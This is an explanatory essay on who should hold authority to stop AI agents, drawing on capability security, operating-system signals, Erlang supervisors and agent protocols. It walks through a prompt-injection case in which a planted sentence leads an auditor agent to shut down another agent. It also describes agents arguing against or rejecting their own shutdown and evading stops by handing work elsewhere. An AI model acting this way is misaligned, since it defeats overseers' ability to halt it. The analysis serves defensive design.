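# Who should hold the authority to stop another AI agent

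## Stop rights, capabilities and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, for example to run code, edit files, query databases or send messages. When several agents share a job, someone may need to stop one while the others continue. A stop right is the authority to pause, cancel, veto, shut down or cut off another agent. Whoever has that authority is the holder, and the agent subject to it is the target.

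Suppose a company wants to remove duplicates from its customer database. A planning agent, or orchestrator, divides the job among subagents. Worker A merges duplicate records, worker B corrects postal addresses, and an auditing agent reads the logs of both. Worker A then begins to delete the records of different people who share a name. Who may stop it? The planner assigned the work but receives only summaries. Worker B detects that records are disappearing, but if it can stop worker A, a fault in worker B could stop worker A when worker A is working correctly. The auditor has the best view of the logs but little information about what the company wanted. The employee who ordered the job is the principal, the person on whose behalf all four agents act. That employee knows what the company wanted but is away at lunch.

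### Kinds of stop

The word "stop" covers at least five different acts, which leave the database in different states.

| Kind of stop | What happens to worker A | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | It halts and keeps its place in the task | Half-finished work, which it can resume |
| Cancel | Its task ends, but the agent stays available | Whatever it had already changed |
| Veto | One proposed deletion does not go ahead | An agent that moves on to the next record |
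| Shutdown | The agent itself ends | Requests already on their way to the database |
| Withdrawal of credentials | It runs on, but the database refuses its requests | Any other access it holds |

An abrupt stop can itself do damage. If a merge deletes a customer's two old records before it writes the new one, a shutdown between those steps loses the customer's records entirely. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt dangerous machines, describes the same problem in chemical plants, where cutting the power mid-reaction can release the gas that the operators wanted to contain. Machinery standards therefore distinguish an immediate power cut from a controlled shutdown.

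Stops also differ in how far they depend on the target. An instruction to halt works only if the agent follows it. But a language model only emits text, and a separate program that holds the account turns that text into action. As Perez points out, revoking the credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open the account) or closing the account therefore takes effect whatever the model produces. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal counterpart, a contract under which the principal can revoke an agent's authority to act without depending, or without wholly depending, on the agent's cooperation. The same paper, drawing on the legal scholar Noam Kolt, warns that stopping an agent may also require intervening on each subagent to which it has handed work.

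### What a stop right has to specify

A usable stop right must specify who holds it, which targets it covers, what evidence justifies a stop, how long the stop lasts, and who may restart the target. Older industries have had to answer all of these questions, often after an accident.

The person who notices a danger often isn't the one qualified to judge it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. Worker B could likewise have the power to recommend stopping worker A without the power to order it. Someone with the authority to order a stop can still misread the evidence. In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed control room alarms to a familiar fault, and a toxic release killed four workers.

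How long a stop lasts and how the agent restarts get less attention than the stop itself. Perez takes the Boeing 737 MAX as a model. The US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, within days of the second crash and before any finding of cause. The order set no end date, and the regulator lifted it only after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before flying again. In the database example, the equivalent would be a rule on who must check what before worker A resumes. If worker A can decide for itself when to resume, the pause does little to constrain it.

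### Access lists and capabilities

Computer security researchers have spent sixty years on the related problem of deciding which program may do what to which resource. One common solution is the access control list, which is stored with the resource and names its permitted users. The list for the customer table might give worker A permission to delete and the auditor permission to read. The alternative is to store the permission with the program as a capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries permission to act on it. Worker A would hold a reference to the table that allows deletion, and the auditor would hold one that allows only reading.

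Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces the capability model to a 1966 design for shared computers, which already included a stop right. A program that set up a subordinate computation received a capability to that computation and could use it to suspend every process inside.

Access lists and capabilities can record the same permissions. In a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, an access list is a column and a program's set of capabilities is a row. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the two differ once programs start to run. With an access list, a program names a resource, for example by its file name, and the system separately checks the program's identity to decide whether it has permission. A capability combines the name and the permission, so nobody can direct a program to a resource without also supplying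 the right to use it.

### Hardy's compiler

The clearest illustration of why that matters is an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) dates it to about 1977 and calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record statistics on language use in a file there. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote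 the billing records.

Every part had worked as designed, and none of the obvious repairs would have solved the problem. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a legitimate right to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to edit the compiler whenever a new one was added. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by declaring whether it was using its own licence or the customer's permission. A request for the billing file under the customer's hat would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs also had authority over things other than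 files.

Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two parties and had no way to keep the two apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program led to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a reference to the output file. The customer has no reference to the billing file and so cannot pass one on. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution, as an architect at Key Logic, which built a capability-based operating system, but his diagnosis holds up without the product.

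Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to ambient authority, which is permission that applies automatically because of a program's identity, whatever task it is doing. The compiler's licence applied to the debugging output even though the compiler never selected it for that purpose.

AI agents can easily become confused deputies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database but the employee does not, so if the agent complies, it uses its own permission on the employee's behalf. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, describes how agents accumulate such permissions. An agent connected to a file system, a database, an email account and a command line has the combined permissions of all four, so an instruction hidden in an email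 can make it run a command.

A stop right can be misused in the same way. Suppose the auditor may shut down any agent in the company by giving its name. Someone inserts a sentence into a customer record saying that worker B is corrupt and that the auditor must shut it down. The auditor reads the sentence in the logs and obeys it. The system checks only that the request came from the auditor, so it shuts worker B down. Requiring anyone who requests a stop to supply a capability for that particular target would block this, because whoever wrote the sentence doesn't have one.

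If the auditor's job is to judge the logs for itself, a convincing forgery can get worker B stopped under any permission scheme. Miller and Shapiro use "permission" for what a program may do directly, and "authority" for every effect it can bring about, including effects that run through other programs. Only the auditor has permission to stop worker B, but anyone whose messages the auditor believes has some authority to do so, which a list of permissions will not show.

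### Attenuation and the revocable forwarder

The standard remedy for excess authority is attenuation, which means passing on a narrower permission than one holds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes this a basic rule for AI agents because every agent acting for a chain of delegators is a potential confused deputy. For example, the planner might have full access to the company's data but let worker A delete only from the customer table.

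*DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes many agent failures to the lack of this narrowing, when an agent gives a subtask broader powers than it needs and those powers outlast the work. The paper proves that attenuation contains several kinds of attack, including an agent enlarging its own authority or reusing a withdrawn permission. It also proves that a monitor that checks capabilities but ignores content and quantity cannot prevent a leak through a channel that the agent may legitimately use and that outsiders can observe. Worker A presents a similar difficulty. It has permission to delete from the customer table, and the permission system cannot distinguish a wrong deletion from a right one, so somebody has to check the records and be able to act on what they find.

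One way to revoke access is to use a revocable forwarder, a proxy that its maker can switch off. It comes from Redell's thesis, *Naming and Protection in Extendable Operating Systems* (1974), which dealt with the conflict between distributing access freely and revoking it later. The conflict arises because a recipient keeps any capability it is given. So the planner keeps its own capability to the customer table and creates two small programs, a forwarder and a switch. The forwarder passes every message it receives to the table, and the switch controls whether the forwarder still points there. Worker A gets the forwarder and uses it as if it were the table, while the planner keeps the switch. When the planner turns off the switch, worker A can no longer reach the table. If worker A has shared the forwarder with a helper, the helper loses access at the same moment, as Miller and colleagues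 point out, because it only ever had the forwarder.

In Miller and Shapiro's code for this pair, the switch has a single operation, "revoke". The planner could therefore give the switch to the auditor, which could then cut off worker A's deletions without gaining any power to read or delete records. The auditor could not restore the access; someone with a direct capability to the table would have to make a new pair. The construction thus determines who can revoke access, which access they can revoke and how it can be restored, but not what evidence should lead the auditor to revoke it.

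However, it has to be the worker's only route to the resource. Miller and Shapiro's version assumes that the resource never gives its clients direct access to itself. A worker with a second password to the database would still be able to use it. Stopping worker A also does not restore the records it has already deleted.

### The two errors

A stop right is over-granted when its holder can stop more, or more easily, than its job requires, which makes wrong stops likely. It is under-granted when it is missing, too narrow or too slow where someone needs it, so harm continues. Perez finds both problems in machines much simpler than an AI agent.

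Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Its effort to prevent needless stops had led to a failure to make a necessary one. Boston's buttons had signs, but in February 2026 riders walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing one. He died ten days later. Boston's transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Riders already had the right to stop the escalator in February, so granting that right more widely would not have changed the outcome.

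Passenger alarms on British trains give passengers a stop right that the railways have deliberately narrowed. The alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. Some passengers do misuse the alarms. One operator counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. But people who pull an alarm need some sign that it has worked. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and noticed little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

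For AI systems, the evidence on which error is more common is lopsided. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. That share may reflect how the incidents were selected as well as widespread under-granting, because a database of harms collects cases in which a stop never came and is unlikely to include useful work that somebody halted needlessly.

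### Why attenuation cannot settle the matter

Worker A's right to delete can be narrowed from all tables to one, then to a few flagged records in that table, then to nothing. Each step reduces the harm the right can do, though the job may suffer. The auditor's right to stop agents can also be narrowed, from every agent to worker A alone, then to worker A after two separate warnings, then to nothing. Each of these steps means that fewer healthy agents are stopped by mistake, but more faulty ones keep running. With no stop right, the auditor can't stop a healthy agent by mistake, but it also can't stop worker A from emptying the table.

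The usual practice of refusing whatever nobody has expressly permitted is also less safe for stop rights than it looks. When an agent is wrongly denied access to a file, someone soon complains that the work has stalled, but a wrongly denied right to stop an agent may go unnoticed until someone tries to use it in an emergency.

Some invented figures show how the balance moves. Let *p* be the share of jobs that go wrong, *d* the share of those that the holder stops, and *f* the share of healthy jobs that it stops by mistake. Let *H* be the harm that a correct stop prevents and *W* the cost of a wrong one. Granting the right pays when

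*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose 10 jobs in 10,000 go wrong, the auditor stops 9 of them along with 2% of the healthy ones (about 200), and each correct stop prevents 100 units of harm. If the auditor can only pause agents, and a needless pause causes 1 unit of harm, the right to stop agents prevents 900 units and causes about 200. If the auditor shuts agents down instead, and a needless shutdown causes 5 units, the right still prevents 900 units but causes about 1,000, so the company would be better off if the auditor didn't have it.

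If the right is narrowed to require stronger evidence, suppose the auditor stops only 5 of the 10 faulty jobs but also only 10 healthy ones. For shutdowns, this turns a net loss of about 100 units into a net gain of 450, but for pauses it reduces the gain from 700 units to 490. The calculation assumes that a pause prevents as much harm as a shutdown, which is true only if someone investigates before the pause ends. It also assumes that only one agent holds the right, and the error rates change when several agents can each halt the same target.

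## Operating systems: which program may kill which

Any computer that runs several programs at once needs a rule for which of them may stop the others, so operating systems have the longest working record of stop rights. A running program is called a process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process a number. On Unix and its descendants, including Linux, a process stops another by using the system call `kill`, which asks the kernel to send the target a signal. Some signals ask the target to finish, and it can catch them and clean up first. SIGKILL ends the target with no chance to respond, SIGSTOP suspends it, and SIGCONT lets it continue.

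### The Unix rule

According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)* page, a process may signal another if both belong to the same user or if the sender is privileged. Programs run by root, the administrator's account, are normally privileged. The rule does not depend on what the target is doing or why anyone wants to stop it.

"The same user" is imprecise because a process has more than one user ID. Its real ID is normally that of the person who started it, and its effective ID determines what it may access. The two differ for programs that run with their owner's permissions no matter who starts them, as some Unix administrative tools do. The sender's real or effective ID must match the target's real or saved ID. For such a tool, the saved ID is its owner's. A user who starts the tool can therefore kill it, even though it has powers the user lacks, unless it has also changed its real ID. In the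 terms used for AI agents, a principal can stop a deputy without having the deputy's authority.

The rule grants too much authority because it treats all of one user's programs as a single party. Suppose the company in the database example runs its planner, workers and auditor under one account. The auditor can then stop worker A, as intended, but worker A can also stop the auditor. A small programming error can do much more damage, because a program that passes −1 to kill in place of a process number signals every process it has permission to signal, except process 1 and, on Linux, itself. Many Unix functions return −1 to report failure. If the planner fails to start a worker, stores the −1 as that worker's number and later tries to stop it, it kills the other agents and everything else running under the account.

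Giving each agent its own account prevents this, but then the auditor can't stop worker A either, unless it has the privilege. Linux lets an administrator grant the power to signal without the rest of root's powers, through a capability called CAP_KILL. This isn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because it doesn't specify a target. It covers every process in a user namespace, a partition of the machine with its own set of user IDs. Unless worker A has a namespace to itself, the administrator can't use CAP_KILL to let the auditor stop only worker A.

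An overseer can send signal 0 to find out before an emergency whether it has the right to stop a process, because signal 0 runs the permission check without delivering anything. A process may send SIGCONT, which resumes a paused process, to any process in its own login session, even another user's, so the right to resume can be wider than the right to pause. When a program signals a group, kill reports success if at least one member received the signal, so success doesn't mean that every member has stopped. A bug in early releases of Linux 2.6 made kill report a refusal if the sender lacked permission for some members of the group, even though it had signalled all the others.

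### Stopping the wrong process

Even a sender with the right permission can hit the wrong target. Process numbers come from a limited range, so the kernel reuses them, and a stop can go astray like this:

1. A monitoring script notes that worker A is process 4211.
2. Worker A finishes. Its parent, the process that started it, collects its exit status, and the kernel frees the number.
3. The kernel gives 4211 to a newly started backup program.
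4. The script tries to stop worker A by sending SIGKILL to 4211.
5. The kernel checks that the script may signal process 4211, and the backup ends.

If the backup belonged to another user, the kernel would refuse the signal unless the script ran as root. The accident is therefore most dangerous when the sender has the broadest authority to stop other processes. A parent has some protection that other processes lack. Its dead child remains as a "zombie" until the parent collects the exit status, and the kernel won't reassign the child's process ID before then.

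### A stop order that an attacker can redirect

An attacker can cause the same result deliberately. Long-running background programs often write their process number to a file so that a script can find and stop them later. *CVE-2018-6536* (Orlitzky, 2018) describes how this could be exploited in Icinga 2, a program for monitoring computer systems. Icinga started as root and switched to a less privileged account before writing the file, so that account could change the number. The script that stopped Icinga ran as root. It read the number, sent that process an interrupt signal, waited up to about thirty seconds, and sent SIGKILL if the process was still running.

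In Orlitzky's scenario, an attacker breaks into Icinga over the network. The account has few permissions, so the attacker writes "1" into the file and waits. The administrator notices odd behaviour and runs the stop script to investigate. The script signals process 1, which is init, the process the rest of the system depends on, and the machine reboots. Linux protects init by delivering only the signals that init has a handler for, but init programs commonly handle the interrupt signal by rebooting.

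The script is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but the authority it misuses is the right to stop a process. The attacker could instead have written the process number of a security tool that ran as root. A single stop order would then have killed the tool and left the compromised Icinga running, and the script would still have printed "Done".

Icinga's developers fixed the script in version 2.8.2 by sending the signal from the less privileged account, much as Tymshare's compiler could switch which permissions it used. The kernel doesn't let that account signal root's processes. But a compromised Icinga can still write a false process ID to avoid being stopped, so an administrator who suspects a break-in needs some other way to find the process.

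Orlitzky also reported the same flaw in Nagios, another monitoring program. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-16888* record describes how an attacker could also use such a file to make systemd, which manages services on most Linux machines, kill privileged processes. Seven years after the first fix, Icinga (2025) announced that its software had the problem again. *CVE-2025-61909 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), traces it to a reload script and a log-management setting, both of which sent signals as root to whatever process number the file contained. This time the attacker could misdirect only SIGHUP and SIGUSR1, which programs often treat as requests to reload. But either signal ends a process that has no handler for it, so the attacker could still kill some programs.

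### Handles in place of numbers

Linux 5.1 introduced a way to signal a process through a process file descriptor, or pidfd, a handle that always refers to the same process. Once that process has ended, a signal sent through the handle fails with an error, even if another process has since received its process ID, according to the Linux manual page *pidfd_send_signal(2)*. In the sequence above, a script that had opened a handle to worker A at step 1 would get an error at step 4 because worker A no longer existed, and the backup would survive.

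A program often starts from a number, however, and if the kernel reuses that number before the program converts it to a handle, the handle refers to the wrong process. The Linux manual's *pidfd_open(2)* page guarantees a correct result for a parent that opens a handle to its own child, as long as no other part of the parent has collected the child's exit status and the parent hasn't set the kernel to discard it. Otherwise, the parent should have the kernel return a handle when creating the child. Other programs can open a handle and use it to check which program it refers to before sending the signal. Jann Horn of Google gave the example of killall, which ends every process with a given name.

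A pidfd also doesn't give its holder permission to signal the process. The kernel still applies the user ID rule to the sender, so worker A could kill the auditor if both ran under one account. A pidfd doesn't prevent the confused deputy problem either, because Linux lets a program open a handle to a process that it has no permission to signal. An attacker could pass a handle for one of root's processes to a privileged script that accepts handles, and the script would use its own authority to kill that process.

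A process can send a signal through a pidfd only if it is in the target's process namespace or one that encloses it, a restriction that helps an overseer. Containers use these namespaces to give a group of processes its own set of process IDs. If the company runs worker A in a container and an auditor in an enclosing namespace, the auditor can stop worker A if it has the right user ID or privilege, but worker A can't signal the auditor this way.

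### Systems where stopping requires a capability

seL4 is a microkernel, a deliberately small kernel of about 10,000 lines of C, with machine-checked proofs that it enforces its access rules. As the seL4 manual explains, a program can do almost nothing without a capability for it. To suspend a thread, the unit of execution, a program must use a capability to that thread's control block, the kernel's record of the thread. It doesn't matter which user the program runs for, and knowing the thread's name or number isn't enough.

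Revoking a capability in seL4 removes every capability derived from it, wherever those are held. According to the manual, a revocation may stop part way if it destroys the thread that requested it or the storage that holds the capability in use. Whoever cuts off a group of programs should therefore not depend on anything inside that group.

seL4's stop right is also broader than an overseer needs. A program can make weaker copies of some capabilities, but separate access rights exist only for message channels, notifications, memory pages and replies. In the seL4 programming reference, the same type of capability serves to suspend a thread, resume it and rewrite its registers. Those registers include the address of the thread's next instruction, so anyone who can suspend worker A can also make it run something else.

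Redell's forwarder suggests a remedy, in which a trusted program keeps the control-block capability and gives the auditor a message channel that accepts only suspend requests. A developer's mailing-list post, *Any reliable way to determine if a thread is suspended?*, describes a similar system, in which a central server manages nearly all capabilities and could route every suspend and resume call through its own code. The developer's problem was that seL4 reports success even when the thread was already suspended. It also doesn't count suspensions, so if the planner and the auditor both suspend worker A, either can resume it without the other's agreement.

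seL4 can also stop a thread without anyone detecting a fault. In one configuration, each thread has a budget of processor time, for example 2,000 microseconds in every 10,000. When a thread has used up its budget, the kernel halts it until the next period and can notify another thread, which decides what to do about it. A spending limit on an AI agent could work in much the same way.

Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, separates the right to stop a process from the right to control it. A program acts on a process through a handle, and each handle has its own list of rights. Fuchsia's *zx_task_kill* page specifies that the caller's handle must include the "destroy" right. A program can remove rights when it duplicates or replaces a handle, and Fuchsia's *RFC-0028* (2019), a design document, calls handle rights "a tool for attenuating privilege". The planner could give the auditor a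 handle with the rights to kill worker A and wait for confirmation, but not to duplicate the handle or transfer it to another program. Fuchsia's design also blocks the attack on Icinga's stop script if the script uses only the handle that Icinga supplies. An attacker who controlled Icinga could then direct the script at init only if they already had a handle with the right to destroy init.

Fuchsia groups processes into jobs, which can contain further jobs. Killing a job ends everything inside it and prevents the job from creating new processes, so a process can't escape by starting others. The call returns before this has finished, so the caller must wait for a termination signal to know that the whole group has ended.

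Fuchsia's list of rights includes one for suspending and resuming threads, but marks it "not yet implemented". An administrator can therefore grant the right to kill more precisely than the right to pause, even though a needless pause usually does less harm than a needless kill.

### Supervision trees in Erlang

A Unix permission or a Fuchsia handle determines who may stop a process, but not when it should be stopped or whether it should be restarted. Supervisors in Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, handle both. An application built with OTP, Erlang's standard set of libraries, arranges its processes in a supervision tree. Worker processes do the application's work, and supervisors start, stop and monitor the workers or other supervisors directly below them.

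According to the manual page for Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour*, a supervisor normally starts its child processes in a listed order and stops them in reverse, so a process that relies on an earlier one ends first. The supervisor signals each worker to shut down, waits up to five seconds by default, and kills the worker if it is still running. A developer can instead choose an immediate kill or an unlimited wait, but an unlimited wait lets a worker whose clean-up never finishes block the shutdown of the whole tree.

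By default, a supervisor waits indefinitely for a child that is also a supervisor to shut down. The manual warns against a shorter wait because a supervisor that dies partway through its own shutdown can leave its children running. A company that abruptly kills an AI orchestrator faces the same risk, since the subagents may keep working with nobody left to stop them.

A supervisor acts when a child process ends. By default it always restarts the child, but a developer can limit restarts to abnormal endings or turn them off. The supervisor can also stop healthy children when another child fails. Under the "one for all" strategy, it ends and restarts all its children. Under "rest for one", it ends and restarts only the failed child and those that started after it. These strategies suit processes that can't safely continue after a process they depend on has lost its state.

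A restart limit prevents an endless cycle of failures. By default, a supervisor allows one restart in five seconds. If that limit is exceeded, it ends all its child processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it either restarts it or ends too. Repeated failure thus passes the decision to a supervisor responsible for more of the application. Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* guide warns that the limits multiply across levels. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a faulty process can restart 100 times before the application stops.

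The guide also advises against letting a child stop its own supervisor. The child would need to know how to reach the supervisor's parent, and the child and supervisor could get stuck waiting for each other to end. Since version 24, developers have been able to mark a child as "significant" instead. The supervisor then shuts down the whole group when that child finishes by itself, so the child needs no authority over other processes.

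Supervision trees rely on the programs in them to cooperate. Any process that has the right names can tell a supervisor to stop one of the supervisor's children, even if it isn't meant to have that power. A supervisor also responds only when a child exits, so worker A could keep deleting the wrong customers as long as it didn't crash. If someone killed worker A without going through the supervisor, the supervisor would restart it under the default settings.

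### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks down

These systems work because a process can affect the rest of the machine only through the kernel, and nothing it writes changes the kernel's rules. An AI agent can get around those rules by persuasion, as with the forged customer record that turned the auditor against worker B. It can also argue against its own shutdown, and if a language model or a tired employee has to confirm the stop, a plausible reason to wait may be enough to delay it. A grace period is also riskier with agents, because an ordinary worker uses its five seconds to run the clean-up code its programmers wrote, but an agent could use them to hand its task to another agent.

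An agent can also move its work beyond the operating system's control. Fuchsia can end all of a job's descendants because the kernel keeps track of them. But if worker A submits the remaining deletions to a cloud service, the resulting process isn't a descendant of anything on the company's machine. Even on a single machine, ending an agent's process may not stop the agent, because a new process can load its instructions, notes and passwords and carry on with the task. A pidfd for the old process would correctly show that it had ended, but couldn't be used to stop the new one.

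Killing a process also doesn't undo what it has already started elsewhere. The kernel can free the memory and close the connections, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment or cancel a job that the agent scheduled with another company. If the language model runs on a provider's computers, work already submitted to it may also continue, and agent frameworks differ in whether cancelling a task stops that work. Whoever has the right to kill worker A's process therefore also needs the power to revoke worker A's credentials.

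## Agent frameworks: who may cancel a task, and whether the work then stops

Agent software can rarely guarantee that a task will stop when it is cancelled. Agents usually communicate with one another and their tools by exchanging messages under a shared protocol. An order to cancel is one of these messages, so it works only if the receiving program reads it and acts on it. By contrast, when the Unix kernel accepts a SIGKILL, it ends the target process regardless of how that process was programmed.

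### Cancelling another company's agent

Suppose worker B, which corrects postal addresses, belongs to an outside firm. The company's planner might reach it through Agent2Agent (A2A). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as an open standard for independent agents that may not be able to see each other's workings. The planner sends worker B a task and can later send a CancelTask request with the task's ID.

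Worker B can refuse a request to cancel a task. The A2A errors that General Intelligence Systems lists include one for a task that isn't in a cancelable state. Even if worker B accepts the request, the work may not stop. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol, the caller should then expect no more updates about the task, if the agent supports cancelling at all. An agent that stopped reporting but kept changing addresses would fit that description.

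A2A lets each agent's developer decide who may cancel a task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a blog post about identity checks for agents, quotes the specification's rule that "Authorization boundaries are defined by each agent's authorization model". The developer may consider the skills a caller requests, the actions within the task, data policies and OAuth scopes, which are labels on an access token that specify what its holder may do. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* notes that version 1.0 does use a caller's verified identity to determine which tasks the caller can see.

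Implementers have filled the gap with broad permissions. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a caller needs one of two scopes to cancel a task, and the same two scopes let it set up notifications about tasks. Agno is a framework for building agents, and its manual page *Cancel Agent Task* says that a caller needs the "agents:run" permission if the system uses scoped permissions. Neither has a permission only for cancelling, so the company couldn't let its auditor cancel worker B's tasks without letting it do other things too. Agno takes the caller's identity from its credentials, so a caller can't pose as another user by writing a different name in the request.

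### Cancelling a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. A client inside the application sends a server a request to run a tool. For worker A, the server might be the program that merges records in the customer database.

In the version documented by Model Context Protocol (2025), either the client or the server could cancel a request it had sent. The protocol's newer draft rules let only the client cancel requests, except that a server may close a stream of notifications. The server should stop the work when the client cancels, but it may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. The server's developer decides which requests can be cancelled.

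Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault could therefore interrupt a merge that nobody wanted to stop.

For jobs that take minutes or hours, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension lets the server return a task ID, which the client uses to check progress, answer questions from the server and request cancellation. The server must acknowledge a cancel request, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards and may end as "completed". The client is allowed to delete its own records of the task as soon as it sends the request, but it then has no easy way to find out if the work continued.

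The design proposal, Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, explains why the promise is so weak. In many systems a separate program does the work and controls whether and when it stops, so the server that receives the order can't determine the outcome. An earlier design returned the task's current state, which a client could have mistaken for the result of cancelling. Returning only an acknowledgement is less misleading, but the client has to check again to find out what happened.

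The proposal also requires servers to check the caller's permission on every request about a task. But according to the proposal, many servers can't tie a task to a particular caller, which leaves the task ID as "the only line of defense". Servers must therefore make IDs too random to guess, and may treat an ID as a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. Such an ID is close to a capability in Hardy's sense.

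Where a task's ID is the only check, anyone who can use it to cancel the task can also read the results and answer the task's questions. To give the auditor only the right to cancel, the company would need something like Redell's forwarder that passes on only cancel requests. When the client uses HTTP, it must also copy the ID into a routing header for load balancers to read, so any load balancer that logs the header also stores an ID that can be used to cancel the task.

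Even when a server accepts cancellation requests, stopping the work depends on whoever wrote the tool. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, a long-running tool has to check periodically for a cancellation marker and exit by itself, because the library doesn't forcibly end the tool's code. This lets a tool that merges customer records check between customers, so it never stops with a record half written. But if its programmer left out the check, the tool will finish all the merges even after a cancellation.

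### Cancelling a teammate

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its agent teams, an experimental feature that users must switch on, one session leads and the others work as teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes two ways to stop a teammate. The lead, itself an AI agent, can send a shutdown request, and the teammate can either accept it and exit or reject it and explain why. If the teammate runs inside the main terminal, the user can select it and stop it with a single key, or interrupt only its current turn.

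A teammate's right to refuse to stop makes sense when it knows more than the lead, for example when stopping halfway through a change would leave the software broken. That right is much harder to justify when the teammate is at fault, because the lead then has to rely on the judgement of the agent it wants to stop. The user can get around a refusal with their key, but only if they are watching.

Several other things can delay or block the lead's request:

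- A teammate finishes its current model request or tool call before it shuts down, so a long command keeps running.
- If Claude Code can't write the request to the teammate's mailbox file, perhaps because the disk is full, the lead gets an error and the teammate gets nothing.
- In auto mode, in which a classifier takes over much of the approving from the user, the classifier reviews every message between agents, including shutdown requests. If it blocks one, the teammate never receives it.

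The classifier can therefore block the lead's stop orders. This could protect a healthy teammate from an order that an attacker planted, but the classifier could also block a legitimate order by mistake and leave a faulty teammate running.

Stopping a teammate may not be final either. If a teammate in the main terminal is no longer running and Claude sends it a message, Claude Code restarts it and restores any saved conversation. Anthropic's manual lists no exception for a teammate that the user stopped, so the lead could apparently restart it by sending it a message.

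In Claude Code, a teammate that begins in planning mode has to send the lead its plan for approval before it changes anything. This step doesn't work as a veto, because Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The check comes later, when the teammate's edits and commands trigger permission prompts that the user has to answer. If the user started the lead with those prompts turned off, the teammates run without them too.

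### The right to stop and the power to stop

These rules mostly settle who has a stop right, meaning whose order to stop counts. Whether the work then stops depends on more than that right. The power to stop an agent is control over something it needs in order to act, such as its process, its credentials or its route to the database, so that the order takes effect whatever the agent does.

An MCP client has the right to cancel a task, but the server's operator has the power to stop the work. In Claude Code, the lead has the right to ask for a stop, while the user has the power to end the session. Anyone who can break the network connection between worker A and its tool also has the power to trigger a cancellation, even if nobody gave them the right to.

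A company that counts only permissions to cancel tasks can misjudge who is able to stop its agents. An auditor with permission to cancel any agent's task appears to have too much authority. But if the tools ignore cancel requests, the auditor has too little, and the company may not find out until it needs to stop an agent.

### Khan's test of six frameworks

An agent framework is a library that runs an agent's steps and gives developers ready-made controls, such as a pause for human approval, a cancel function and a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those controls have the power that their names suggest. Khan's definition of a real stop has four parts:

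1. While a person is deciding whether to approve an action, none of the run's gated actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the caller has learned that a run was cancelled or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action "takes effect" once the tool can no longer undo it by itself, for example when the tool hands over an email for delivery. A tool can therefore keep computing after a cancellation without breaking the fourth rule, as long as nothing reaches the outside world.

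No framework formally promises to follow all of these rules. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and their makers' descriptions. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes its approval control as a way to pause "graph execution", which a reader would take to mean the whole workflow. The study therefore measures the gap between what operators are likely to expect and what they get, and some of the behaviour may be deliberate.

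The tests used no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each test was a tiny workflow of ordinary functions in which the "action" added a line to a log. Khan set the condition for failure before running each one. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
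|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No; it rejects time limits it can't enforce |
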